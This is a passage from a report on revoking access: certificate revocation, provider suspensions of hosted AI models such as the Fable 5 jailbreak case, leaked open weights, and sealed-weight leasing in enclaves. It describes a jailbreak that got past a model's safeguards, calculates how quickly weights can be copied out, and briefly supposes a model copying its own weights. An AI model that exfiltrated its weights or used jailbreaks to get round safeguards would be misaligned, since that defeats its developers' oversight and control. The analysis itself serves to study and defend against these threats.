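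Google instead compiled a short list of important revocations and sent it to Chrome in advance. The revocations it covered usually appeared on the list within a day or two. But Google capped the list at 250 kilobytes, and it contained only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues found.

These measurements cover the browsers of 2015, not current ones, but they show that for years an issuer could correctly revoke a certificate without most users ever knowing.

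### Failing open

When a browser tries to check a certificate's status and gets no answer, it can fail closed, which means refusing the connection, or fail open, which means accepting the certificate as though the check had succeeded. Most browsers in the 2015 tests failed open when they couldn't learn the status of a website's own certificate. Internet Explorer 11 refused the connection, and version 10 asked the user.

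Browser makers had a practical reason not to fail closed. When an issuer's server breaks down, a browser that fails closed can't open pages that a less careful browser can, and users will blame the stricter browser. Some makers also argued that failing closed would turn the issuers' servers into single points of failure and attractive targets for attack. Liu and colleagues replied that issuers could distribute copies of their responses widely, as large websites do with their pages, and that refusing connections might push unreliable issuers to improve.

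Failing open protects users against accidents by issuers but not against a capable thief. To use a stolen key, a thief usually has to get between the visitor and the real website, for example by controlling a wireless network. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out that an attacker in that position can easily block the online check too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate.

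### How long a stolen certificate works

Suppose an owner reports a stolen key at time d, and the certificate expires at time e. Let p be the time the issuer takes to publish the revocation, and v the longest time for which a browser may rely on an older list or answer. If the browser checks successfully, then

withdrawal delay ≤ min(p + v, e − d)

If the browser fails open or doesn't check, the delay is the whole remaining lifetime, e − d.

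The industry's rules require issuers to revoke within 24 hours in certain circumstances, so let p be one day. Most lists were valid for less than a day, so v is about one day. OCSP answers could last longer, up to ten days according to *Timing Matrix*, a summary of the rules as of August 2020. The table compares a certificate of 398 days, the longest the rules allowed until March 2026, with one of 160 hours. The averages assume that the theft happens at a random time and that the owner renews only at expiry.

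| What the browser does | 398-day certificate | 160-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a list valid for one day | up to 2 days | up to 2 days |
| Relies on an OCSP answer valid for ten days | up to 11 days | up to 6.7 days |
| Fails open or never checks, worst case | 398 days | 6.7 days |
| Fails open or never checks, average | 199 days | 3.3 days |

Revoking a certificate is faster than waiting for it to expire, provided revocation checks work. If they fail, a long-lived certificate can leave visitors exposed for months, while a short-lived one exposes them for at most a few extra days. A short-lived certificate can even expire before an old OCSP response about it does, in which case revoking it doesn't help a browser relying on that response.

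These figures assume that the owner gets a new key. Certificates are public, so if the owner renews with the stolen key, the thief can use the new certificate. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues observed kept the old key. An automated system that renews every six days without changing the key would not stop the thief.

### The move to short lifetimes

The industry has since moved much closer to Rivest's position. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates. Its first rules allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. In April 2025, it voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported the cut. Five authorities abstained and nobody voted against.

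CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes, such as the risk that a domain changes hands while its old certificate is still valid. It also argues that revocation lists and online checks do not adequately protect users at the scale of the internet, partly because several parties must act before a revocation has any effect. It calls expiry dates, and their enforcement by browsers, "incredibly reliable", but keeps revocation as a complement.

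According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. The limits apply only to new certificates, and Stanford University IT notes that older ones with longer lifetimes still work. A 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 will therefore remain valid until April 2027. The rules bind issuers only because browser makers enforce them, so verifiers now limit how old the evidence can be, as Rivest wanted. However, the limit is the same for a bank and a hobby site.

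Let's Encrypt has gone further and now lets any user choose certificates valid for 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), announcing this in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives the unreliability of revocation as a reason. The short lifetime is optional except for certificates that identify a server by its numerical internet address, since such addresses change hands more often than names. Let's Encrypt plans to shorten its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years, but it has no plan to make 160 hours the default because not every site has fully automated its renewals. A site using 160-hour certificates needs at least 55 a year, whereas a single 398-day certificate covers the whole year.

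### When the issuer is down

A holder keeps access if the issuer's revocation list doesn't get through but loses it if a renewal doesn't, so expiry fails closed. Browser makers who would not block a visit whenever a revocation check failed can accept this, probably because a website has days to retry a renewal, while a check during a visit has to succeed in a fraction of a second.

The spare time depends on how early holders renew. Let T be the term, m the time left when holders normally renew, and L the length of an outage at the issuer. If renewals are spread evenly, no holder loses access while L is below m. Between m and T, the share of holders cut off is

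(L − m)/(T − m)

Suppose websites renew their 160-hour certificates when 80 hours remain. If the issuer is down for three days, no website is cut off. After five days half of them are, and after 160 hours all of them are. If programs renew a one-hour access token when ten minutes remain, a half-hour outage cuts off 40% of them and a one-hour outage cuts off all of them. Renewing earlier delays the first losses, but an outage as long as the full term still cuts off every holder.

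If a website's certificate authority is down, the site can get a certificate from another one, since any authority can issue certificates for any domain. For the same reason, one authority's refusal to renew a certificate doesn't necessarily take a site off the web. When a service accepts tokens only from its own login server, a user who is refused a new token can't get one elsewhere, but neither can anyone else during an outage. The operator could let its machines accept expired tokens until the login server recovers, but this would give anyone who wanted to keep using the service after being refused a new token a reason to attack the login server.

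## Withdrawing access to a model that its developer hosts (2019 to 2026)

A company that hosts its own AI model runs both the login server and the machines that run the model. When a user sends a prompt, one of the company's servers checks which account it came from and either passes it to the model or returns an error. To end a user's access, the company sets its servers to refuse further requests from that account. The user can't prevent this, just as a guest on a leased machine couldn't stop the owner from shutting it down.

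A user of a hosted model can also take away less than a guest with root access, because the user receives only the model's outputs, not its weights.

Suppose the provider gives notice n, needs time p to get the new rule to all its servers, and lets requests already under way run for at most r. Then

withdrawal delay ≤ n + p + r

In a made-up example, the developer gives no notice, the servers take one minute to start refusing new requests (p), and requests already running take up to ten minutes to finish (r). Access then ends within 11 minutes. If the servers accept signed access tokens without checking with the login server, p can be as long as a token's remaining lifetime. An agent that works for hours doesn't necessarily make r longer, because it sends the model many separate requests and the server can refuse the next one.

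### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version straight away and larger ones over the following months, ending with the full model in November. This staged release gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse between steps, but OpenAI couldn't recall weights it had already published.

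OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From 2020 it let customers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over a network. In a 2022 paper, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a model but restricts what they can do with it, and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this, because users can tamper with software that runs on their own hardware. Unlike staged release, which controls only when access begins, structured access also lets the developer end it.

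### What a provider can switch off

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classifies 20 mechanisms for governing a model while people are using it, and examines which of them four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already offer. Several of these mechanisms control access. Together with the programmes and contracts that providers use, they allow a provider to withdraw access at several levels:

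| What the provider withdraws | Who loses access | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| An API key, the secret string a program sends with each request | Programs that use that key | The customer's other keys |
| An account | One person or organisation | A new account, if the provider doesn't recognise the customer |
| A place in a vetted programme | One approved organisation | Models on general sale |
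| A contract with the maker of another product | People who reach the model through that product | Direct accounts with the provider |
| Supply through a cloud reseller | That reseller's customers | The provider's own service and other resellers |
| Service in a region | Customers in that region | Requests sent by way of another region |
| A model | Everyone who uses it | The provider's other models |

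A provider can also slow a customer down without ending access. In documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic's first usage tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier allowed 4,000.

According to Ansari, 15 of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Ansari tests each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds tools around it. Access control by account or key is adequate against three of the 12, partly adequate against two and inadequate against one, and it doesn't apply to the other six. An off-switch for a running deployment is adequate against two, partly adequate against five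 and inadequate against two.

No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model on its own servers. This is expected, since whoever runs the servers also controls the point where access is enforced. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove the model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, but account checks outside the model can still work afterwards.

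These ratings are one author's judgements. A second person re-rated the technical readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. Providers' documentation is better evidence that a control exists than that it works under attack.

Ansari also notes that providers authenticate accounts and trace requests to them, but that this is less thorough than the identity checks regulators require of banks. A provider may know which account sent a request but not the citizenship of the person who typed it.

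### A lease on model service

An API key usually works until someone revokes it, so ordinary access to a hosted model is not strictly a lease. *AI-Paging* (Chraiti and Saimler, 2026) proposes a design for mobile networks in which every use of a model requires a lease with an expiry time. The design is named after paging, the process a mobile network uses to locate a phone, because the network similarly finds where to run an AI task.

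Suppose a translation app needs quick answers and must keep its data in Europe. It sends these requirements to the network operator, whose controller turns them into a service contract and gives the app an access token and a stable name for the service. The network has not yet opened a path to any model. The controller lists the places that could run a suitable model, removes those that would break the contract, and ranks the rest by load and network conditions. It then requests a lease, which Chraiti and Saimler call a COMMIT, from the best candidate. If the candidate rejects the request, it returns a reason, and the controller tries the next one, continuing if necessary until it reaches a time limit.

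Once a candidate has accepted, the network installs rules that direct the app's traffic to it. These rules carry the lease's identifier and expiry time. The network must remove them when the lease expires, or if the controller revokes the lease early, for example because it has detected abuse.

If a phone moves during a session, or the machine serving it becomes overloaded, the controller obtains a second lease at a new location, installs the new rules, and switches the traffic over in one step. It lets the old path finish its work for a fixed period, the drain time, before releasing the first lease. This avoids a gap in service, but the app has two leases during the overlap, so the controller would have to revoke both to cut it off then.

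Chraiti and Saimler compared a prototype of AI-Paging with two simpler arrangements, one that tied each app to a fixed server and one that redirected traffic without requiring a lease. Traffic rules stayed active without a valid lease for between 17% and 35% of simulated time under the simpler arrangements, and for none of it under AI-Paging in any of the five scenarios. This result follows almost directly from the design, since neither alternative ties its rules to leases. It is more informative that AI-Paging took about as long as the alternatives to set up a session, and that few requests failed when sessions moved.

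The tests used short leases to check that the rules were removed at expiry, and the results don't include how long a revocation takes. The design enforces leases in the network, by controlling the path to the model. If an app could reach the server by another path, removing the rules wouldn't stop it, so the server would also need to check the lease.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a vetted-access programme for defending computer systems.

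Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

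The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said the same day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

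Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those that appear dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When this happens, Fable tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

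Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had to re-enable it separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

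The dates are well established. The account of how dangerous the jailbreak was comes mainly from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale.

### Selecting users by facts nobody has checked

Anthropic cut off Americans as well because a provider can select users only by attributes it has verified. Suppose an order covers a share f of a model's users, and the provider has verified that a share v of the remaining users are outside the order. To be sure of complying, the provider must cut off everyone except those verified users, so

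share cut off = 1 − (1 − f)v

The share of all users who lose access unnecessarily is (1 − f)(1 − v), where f is the share of users who are foreign nationals and v is the share of the other users whose nationality the provider has verified. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are foreign nationals. If the provider has verified nobody's nationality, v is zero and all 1,000 lose access, including the 300 whom the order doesn't cover. If it has verified 90% of those 300, it can keep serving 270 people and cuts off 730, 30 of them unnecessarily.

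The provider could instead cut off only the users it knows to be foreign nationals. Users whose nationality is unknown would then keep access, as with a browser that fails open. A provider facing an order with immediate effect is unlikely to risk leaving some foreign nationals with access.

A user's location doesn't reliably show their nationality. A server that accepted only requests from the United States would admit foreign nationals living there, whom the directive covered, and reject Americans travelling abroad. Even the vetted Mythos partners lost access at first, presumably because approving an organisation doesn't confirm the nationality of each employee who uses the model. But having a list of known organisations probably made it easier to restore access for some of them before the controls ended.

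Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for the law firm's clients, concludes that AI companies need to evaluate whether they should have internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future suspension narrower, but they would require collecting identity documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong. They also wouldn't stop a determined user from borrowing someone else's verified account.

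### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Unlike Anthropic's users, who had no warning, users of Cursor had eleven weeks' notice. Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

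OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for and said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including its forthcoming Astra. It did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, but said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

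The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed the program Grok Build. The program now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company has explained these protections in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether they address the concern OpenAI raised in August.

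In the formula above, n was initially 76 days, and p and r hardly mattered. The long notice gave developers time to prepare and the two companies time to negotiate, and in the end OpenAI withdrew nothing. A provider that believed a customer was actively misusing a model would be unlikely to want to wait that long.

Even if OpenAI had gone ahead, developers could have entered their own API keys in Cursor and paid OpenAI's standard prices. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the change as the removal of OpenAI's models from the selection that Cursor managed for its users. Popular AI warned at the time, in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), that a personal key would not fully replace access through Cursor, because several of the editor's most convenient features depend on it.

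OpenAI was therefore planning to stop supplying a company while continuing to serve that company's users. This would avoid cutting off developers, but it would only partly address distrust of SpaceX. A developer with a personal key would be OpenAI's direct customer, but the model's outputs would still appear in an editor that SpaceX owns.

### What remains after a model is withdrawn

A developer that cuts off access to a model can't take back the answers the model has already given. Fable was available for three days before its suspension, and anyone who had used it to find a flaw in a program still knew about the flaw afterwards. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days, which can help it discover what a misuser obtained but not take it back. Outputs can also help train a competing model, a process called distillation. OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX covers outputs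 as well as models, so it relies on a contract for limits that a server can't enforce once it has sent the outputs.

Users may also be able to get the same help from another model. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, even the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. If this is right, suspending Fable inconvenienced its users but left the capability that had alarmed the government available in other models.

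This argument covers only what the jailbreak produced. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Fable uses the same underlying model. A universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks, might have given Fable's users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable, but the government had to decide without knowing whether somebody soon would.

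A suspension therefore withdraws only the capability that users can't get from the best substitute still available to them. Anthropic and several partners have proposed a scale for jailbreaks with a similar first criterion, which is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The other three criteria are the number of harmful tasks the jailbreak works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. A suspension withdraws less as competitors improve, and no provider can switch off a substitute whose weights anyone can download.

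### Who should be able to cut users off

The main argument for letting providers cut off access is speed. A provider can see an attack in its own logs and stop it within minutes, while a court might need weeks. Anthropic's safeguards already depend on this ability, because the company accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed and relies on monitoring to detect them and shut them down. For the most severe jailbreaks, it has promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

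A provider also has reasons to keep selling a dangerous model, because suspending it costs money and helps competitors. This is an argument for letting governments block models themselves. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It complied with the directive but said it did not meet those standards. It also argued that if every provider had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

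That last argument is persuasive if the government's only evidence was the narrow jailbreak, but weaker if officials feared that the same method would lead to something broader. The letter's lack of detail made it hard for Anthropic or anyone else to tell which was the case. That is a good reason to require the government to give its grounds, at least to the provider.

The people who lose access have had little say in either kind of decision. Anthropic described the suspended model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In the Cursor case, developers depended on a contract they had never seen between two companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European law gives cloud customers the right to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. These rules don't protect customers whose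 provider withdraws the service, and nobody has yet ruled on whether they cover access to AI models.

Providers can also withdraw access to weaken competitors. IDC argued that the Cursor decision made model access a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI said its reason was SpaceX's record with contracts. Both explanations may be true, and customers can't easily tell a safety decision from a commercial one when the same company makes both.

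Hosting can give a provider some independence from a government customer. OpenAI says that under its agreement with the US Department of War, it deploys its models only through the cloud, runs the safety systems itself and retains full discretion over them. But a government that can compel the provider can use the same servers to cut off everyone else. The directive to Anthropic alone affected users around the world in one evening. OpenAI also came under pressure; DW reports that it was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

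An emergency justifies cutting off access before anyone has finished examining the evidence, but this justification weakens over time. Anthropic mentioned no end date in its statements about the June directive, which stayed in force until the government chose to lift it. A law could instead end each emergency suspension after, say, seven days unless the authority renews it and gives the provider its reasons. A government facing a real danger could keep renewing the suspension. If it had acted on a misunderstanding, as Anthropic believed, users would get the model back without waiting for officials to admit the mistake.

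Commercial cut-offs are rarely as urgent, so there is less excuse for short notice. Contracts could guarantee a minimum notice period to people who use a model through another company's product, with an exception for customers who are misusing the model. The exception would need careful drafting, because OpenAI's complaint about SpaceX concerned misuse that OpenAI expected from past experience, not misuse it had found in Cursor.

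## Withdrawing a model whose weights have been copied (2023 to 2026)

A provider can cut off a hosted model because every request passes through its servers. Somebody with a plain copy of the weights can run the model without those servers. A developer could supply the weights with a program that checks an expiry date, but the holder can load them into another program that doesn't check, so the developer can't enforce the date. The workstation with an expired copy of latex in 1989 could also have kept using it, but Gray and Cheriton could assume that its software would follow the lease protocol.

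*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after publishing a model's weights, developers have no central place from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute it, and calls such a model "impossible to retract". Developers can build a watermark into the model's output, or a fingerprint into the model itself, to trace later versions to their source. Both are harder to maintain when users have the weights, and tracing a copy does not stop anyone from running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt an update.

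### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

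On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, to remove copies of LLaMA, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the model, and GitHub removed the script the next day. But people could still get LLaMA elsewhere, and it later returned to Hugging Face. In September 2026, *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* on Hugging Face offered the largest version of the model in several file sizes.

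On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later. They explained on Hugging Face that they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required for all their new models, and that they would release the model again as soon as possible. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

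More than two years later, in June 2026, the developers' account, Hugging Face's *WizardLM*, listed no public models. The unofficial copy at Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* was still online in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though some of these may have been repeat downloads by the same person or automated system. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) still listed the model in May 2026, so people could use it without downloading it.

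After Microsoft withdrew the model, only unofficial copies remained. This may have left users slightly worse off, because they now have to trust that a stranger uploaded the files unaltered.

### Ending the licence

When a licence to use a model ends, further use may become unlawful, but the model file works as well as before. One LLaMA copy on Hugging Face carries a notice that only people to whom Meta has granted access should use it. Someone who ignores the notice breaks a legal condition but can still run the model.

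Legal action works best against people whom the developer can find and who have something to lose. A company that sells a product based on LLaMA without permission risks a lawsuit, and large websites usually respond to copyright notices, but an anonymous 4chan user faces little legal risk.

Microsoft may not have been able to end the permission to use WizardLM-2, because the model came with the Apache 2.0 licence. The terms of this standard open-source licence make the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable, subject to its conditions. A court might have to decide whether researchers who had skipped a required step could grant such a licence on Microsoft's behalf.

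A developer could instead license its weights for one year. This would be a lease in the legal sense, with a court as the enforcement point. If the holder kept using the model after the year ended, the withdrawal delay would include the time to discover the use, identify the user and win the case.

### How long copying takes

Let a model have P parameters, each stored in b bytes, and let the connection carry r bits a second. A byte is eight bits, so

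copying time = 8Pb / r

The LLaMA files on Hugging Face fit this well. The 65-billion-parameter model takes up 64.6 gigabytes at about one byte per parameter and 121 at two bytes. The second figure is below the expected 130 apparently because the page counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout.

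| Connection speed | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | WizardLM-2, 141 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 1.2 days | 2.6 days | 9.3 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.9 hours | 6.3 hours | 22.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 17 minutes | 38 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 1.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 13 minutes |

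WizardLM-2 was online for a few hours, which was plenty for somebody with a gigabit connection.

Suppose a developer puts a trillion-parameter model on its own machine and leases the machine for a day to a customer with root access. The developer will wipe the disk when the lease ends, as Shirako's sites did. If the customer can send out a gigabit a second, they can copy the whole model in 2.2 hours, well before the developer wipes the disk.

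A one-hour lease looks safer because the term is shorter than the copying time. But the customer can send out 450 gigabytes in the first hour, renew, and finish during the third lease. Wiping the machine doesn't delete the parts that have already left. With a term of T seconds, the number of leases the customer needs is

8Pb / (rT), rounded up

At 10 megabits a second, copying the weights takes about 9.3 days, which requires ten one-day leases or 223 one-hour leases. Shorter leases give the developer more opportunities to notice the traffic and refuse renewal, but they don't slow the copying if the developer notices nothing.

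Limiting outgoing traffic is more useful. To prevent a terabyte from leaving during a year of access, the developer must keep the connection below about 254 kilobits a second. That allows roughly 5,000 English words a second, so a service that only produces text could operate within the limit. However, a customer who accepts somewhat worse answers can first compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which halves the safe limit. The limit also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The same arithmetic applies to a model that tries to copy its own weights.

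### Leasing sealed weights

Some customers need to run a model on their own machines, for example a hospital that may not send patient records to anyone else. A developer that won't hand over plain weights can try to lease encrypted ones instead. The scheme relies on an enclave and on attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the software it is running. It would work like this:

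1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer. The customer can make any number of copies, all of them useless without the key.
2. The customer starts the developer's program in an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent Intel processors with NVIDIA's AI chips. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has, and the protected area extends over an encrypted link to the AI chips.
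3. The hardware measures the program as it loads and signs the result. The program sends this attestation to the developer's key service.
4. The key service checks that the hardware is genuine, that the program is an approved version, and that the attestation is new, because the customer could otherwise replay an old one. It also checks that the lease is still valid. It then sends the key in a form that only this enclave can read.
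5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts to answer requests.
6. Before the term ends, the program asks the key service for a renewal. If the service refuses or doesn't answer in time, the program erases the key and the decrypted weights and shuts down.

The customer then has only the encrypted file. As in the 1989 file cache, the program that ends access runs on the holder's machine, but here the hardware is supposed to prevent the holder from changing the program.

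*EigenAI* (2026) uses a similar key service to protect users' requests and the model's outputs. The service splits the key among several servers, so no server can decrypt anything alone. Each server releases its part only to an enclave that passes attestation. The enclave assembles the key in memory and erases it after use. A developer could use the same mechanism to protect weights.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. It also finds that enclaves on ordinary processors can be more cost-efficient than those on NVIDIA's H100 AI chips, so a leaseholder might not always need AI chips.

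Much recent research addresses a different threat, in which a customer wants to hide data from a cloud company. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system that assumes the cloud company follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it can observe. That is reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but not for a leaseholder who wants to keep the model. *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for attesting to the properties of large models, makes the more suitable assumption that the attacker controls the host machine but the processor and AI chip still work as promised.

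### One running copy per lease

Attestation proves which program is running in an enclave, but not how many copies of it are running. A customer who has paid for one copy of a model could start the same program in a hundred enclaves, and all of them would pass attestation.

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for databases and similar applications, where an attacker can corrupt shared records by starting extra copies. Its system, LLD, gives each application a lease with its own identity number, and only one running instance can hold that lease at a time.

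A new instance chooses a random number for itself, proves to a lease server that it is genuine, and requests the lease. If no other instance holds the lease, the server grants it, and only then can the instance receive its secrets. Otherwise the instance shuts itself down. Trusted software around the application checks the lease at least once a second and before any operation that could send data out of the enclave, so an instance that has lost its lease can't answer any more requests.

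These leases expire for the same reason as those in the 1989 file cache. When an instance stops responding, the lease server can't distinguish a crash from a pause by the machine's operator, but it can let a new instance start after a known wait.

Fernandez and colleagues assume that every clock is within ε of true time, so two clocks can differ by up to 2ε. If the enclave checks its lease every P seconds and the lease ends at time LT, the server gives the lease to nobody else until

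LT + 2ε + P

For example, if a lease ends after 10 seconds, ε is 0.1 seconds and P is 1 second, the server waits until 11.2 seconds have passed. A model leased in this way would have a withdrawal delay of

withdrawal delay ≤ (g + t_s − d) + 2ε + P

where g is again the start of the lease, t_s its term and d the time of the decision to end access.

A dishonest operator could also restore a copy of the lease records from before a lease expired. LLD prevents this with a separate device containing a counter that can only go up. If the counter in the records is behind the one in the device, the records are old.

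The protection added less than 12% overhead in a test with the MariaDB database. A small cluster running Dqlite, the database LLD uses for its own lease records, lost between 43% and 49% of its performance. Fernandez and colleagues did not test AI models or describe the design of the trusted clock in the paper.

LLD's leases would let a developer sell ten leases to a customer and be confident that no more than ten copies were running. But lease terms of a few seconds suit a database better than a large model. An instance that misses a renewal has to reload its weights, and loading a terabyte takes 100 seconds even at 10 gigabytes a second. Customers would probably insist on longer terms so that a brief network fault didn't interrupt their work, which would make withdrawal slower.

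### Attacks on enclaves

Like T-Lease, LLD relies on an enclave that nobody can break, but researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the main enclave designs, cites attacks presented at a leading security conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret, on which attestation depends, from one generation of AMD server processors. An attacker with such a secret might be able to pass off an ordinary program as an approved enclave and so get the key from the key service.

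Some published attacks require physical access to the machine. This gives some protection to a customer of a cloud company with guarded buildings, but a leaseholder who runs the model on their own machine already has physical access and can use it throughout the lease.

A holder who tampers with the clock can run the model for longer than agreed. A holder who extracts the weights gets an ordinary file, and can publish it. A single unencrypted copy therefore defeats the scheme for every customer, however carefully the others have kept to their leases. If each of n machines has a chance q of losing the weights in a given year, and the machines are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

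1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of a thousand machines has a one in a thousand chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 63%. These numbers are made up, and real machines aren't independent, because a flaw usually affects a whole type of processor. There might be several years with no exposure and then a flaw that exposes most of the machines at once.

When an attack on a type of processor becomes public, the key service can stop accepting that type. This protects weights that haven't leaked yet, but it also cuts off honest customers with the same hardware. Sealed weights are much safer than a plain file and less safe than a hosted model. Sealing is reasonable for a commercial model that its owner would rather not lose, but not for a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Some proposals would put the licence in the AI chip itself, so that the chip stopped working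 if the licence wasn't renewed.

### Copying through outputs

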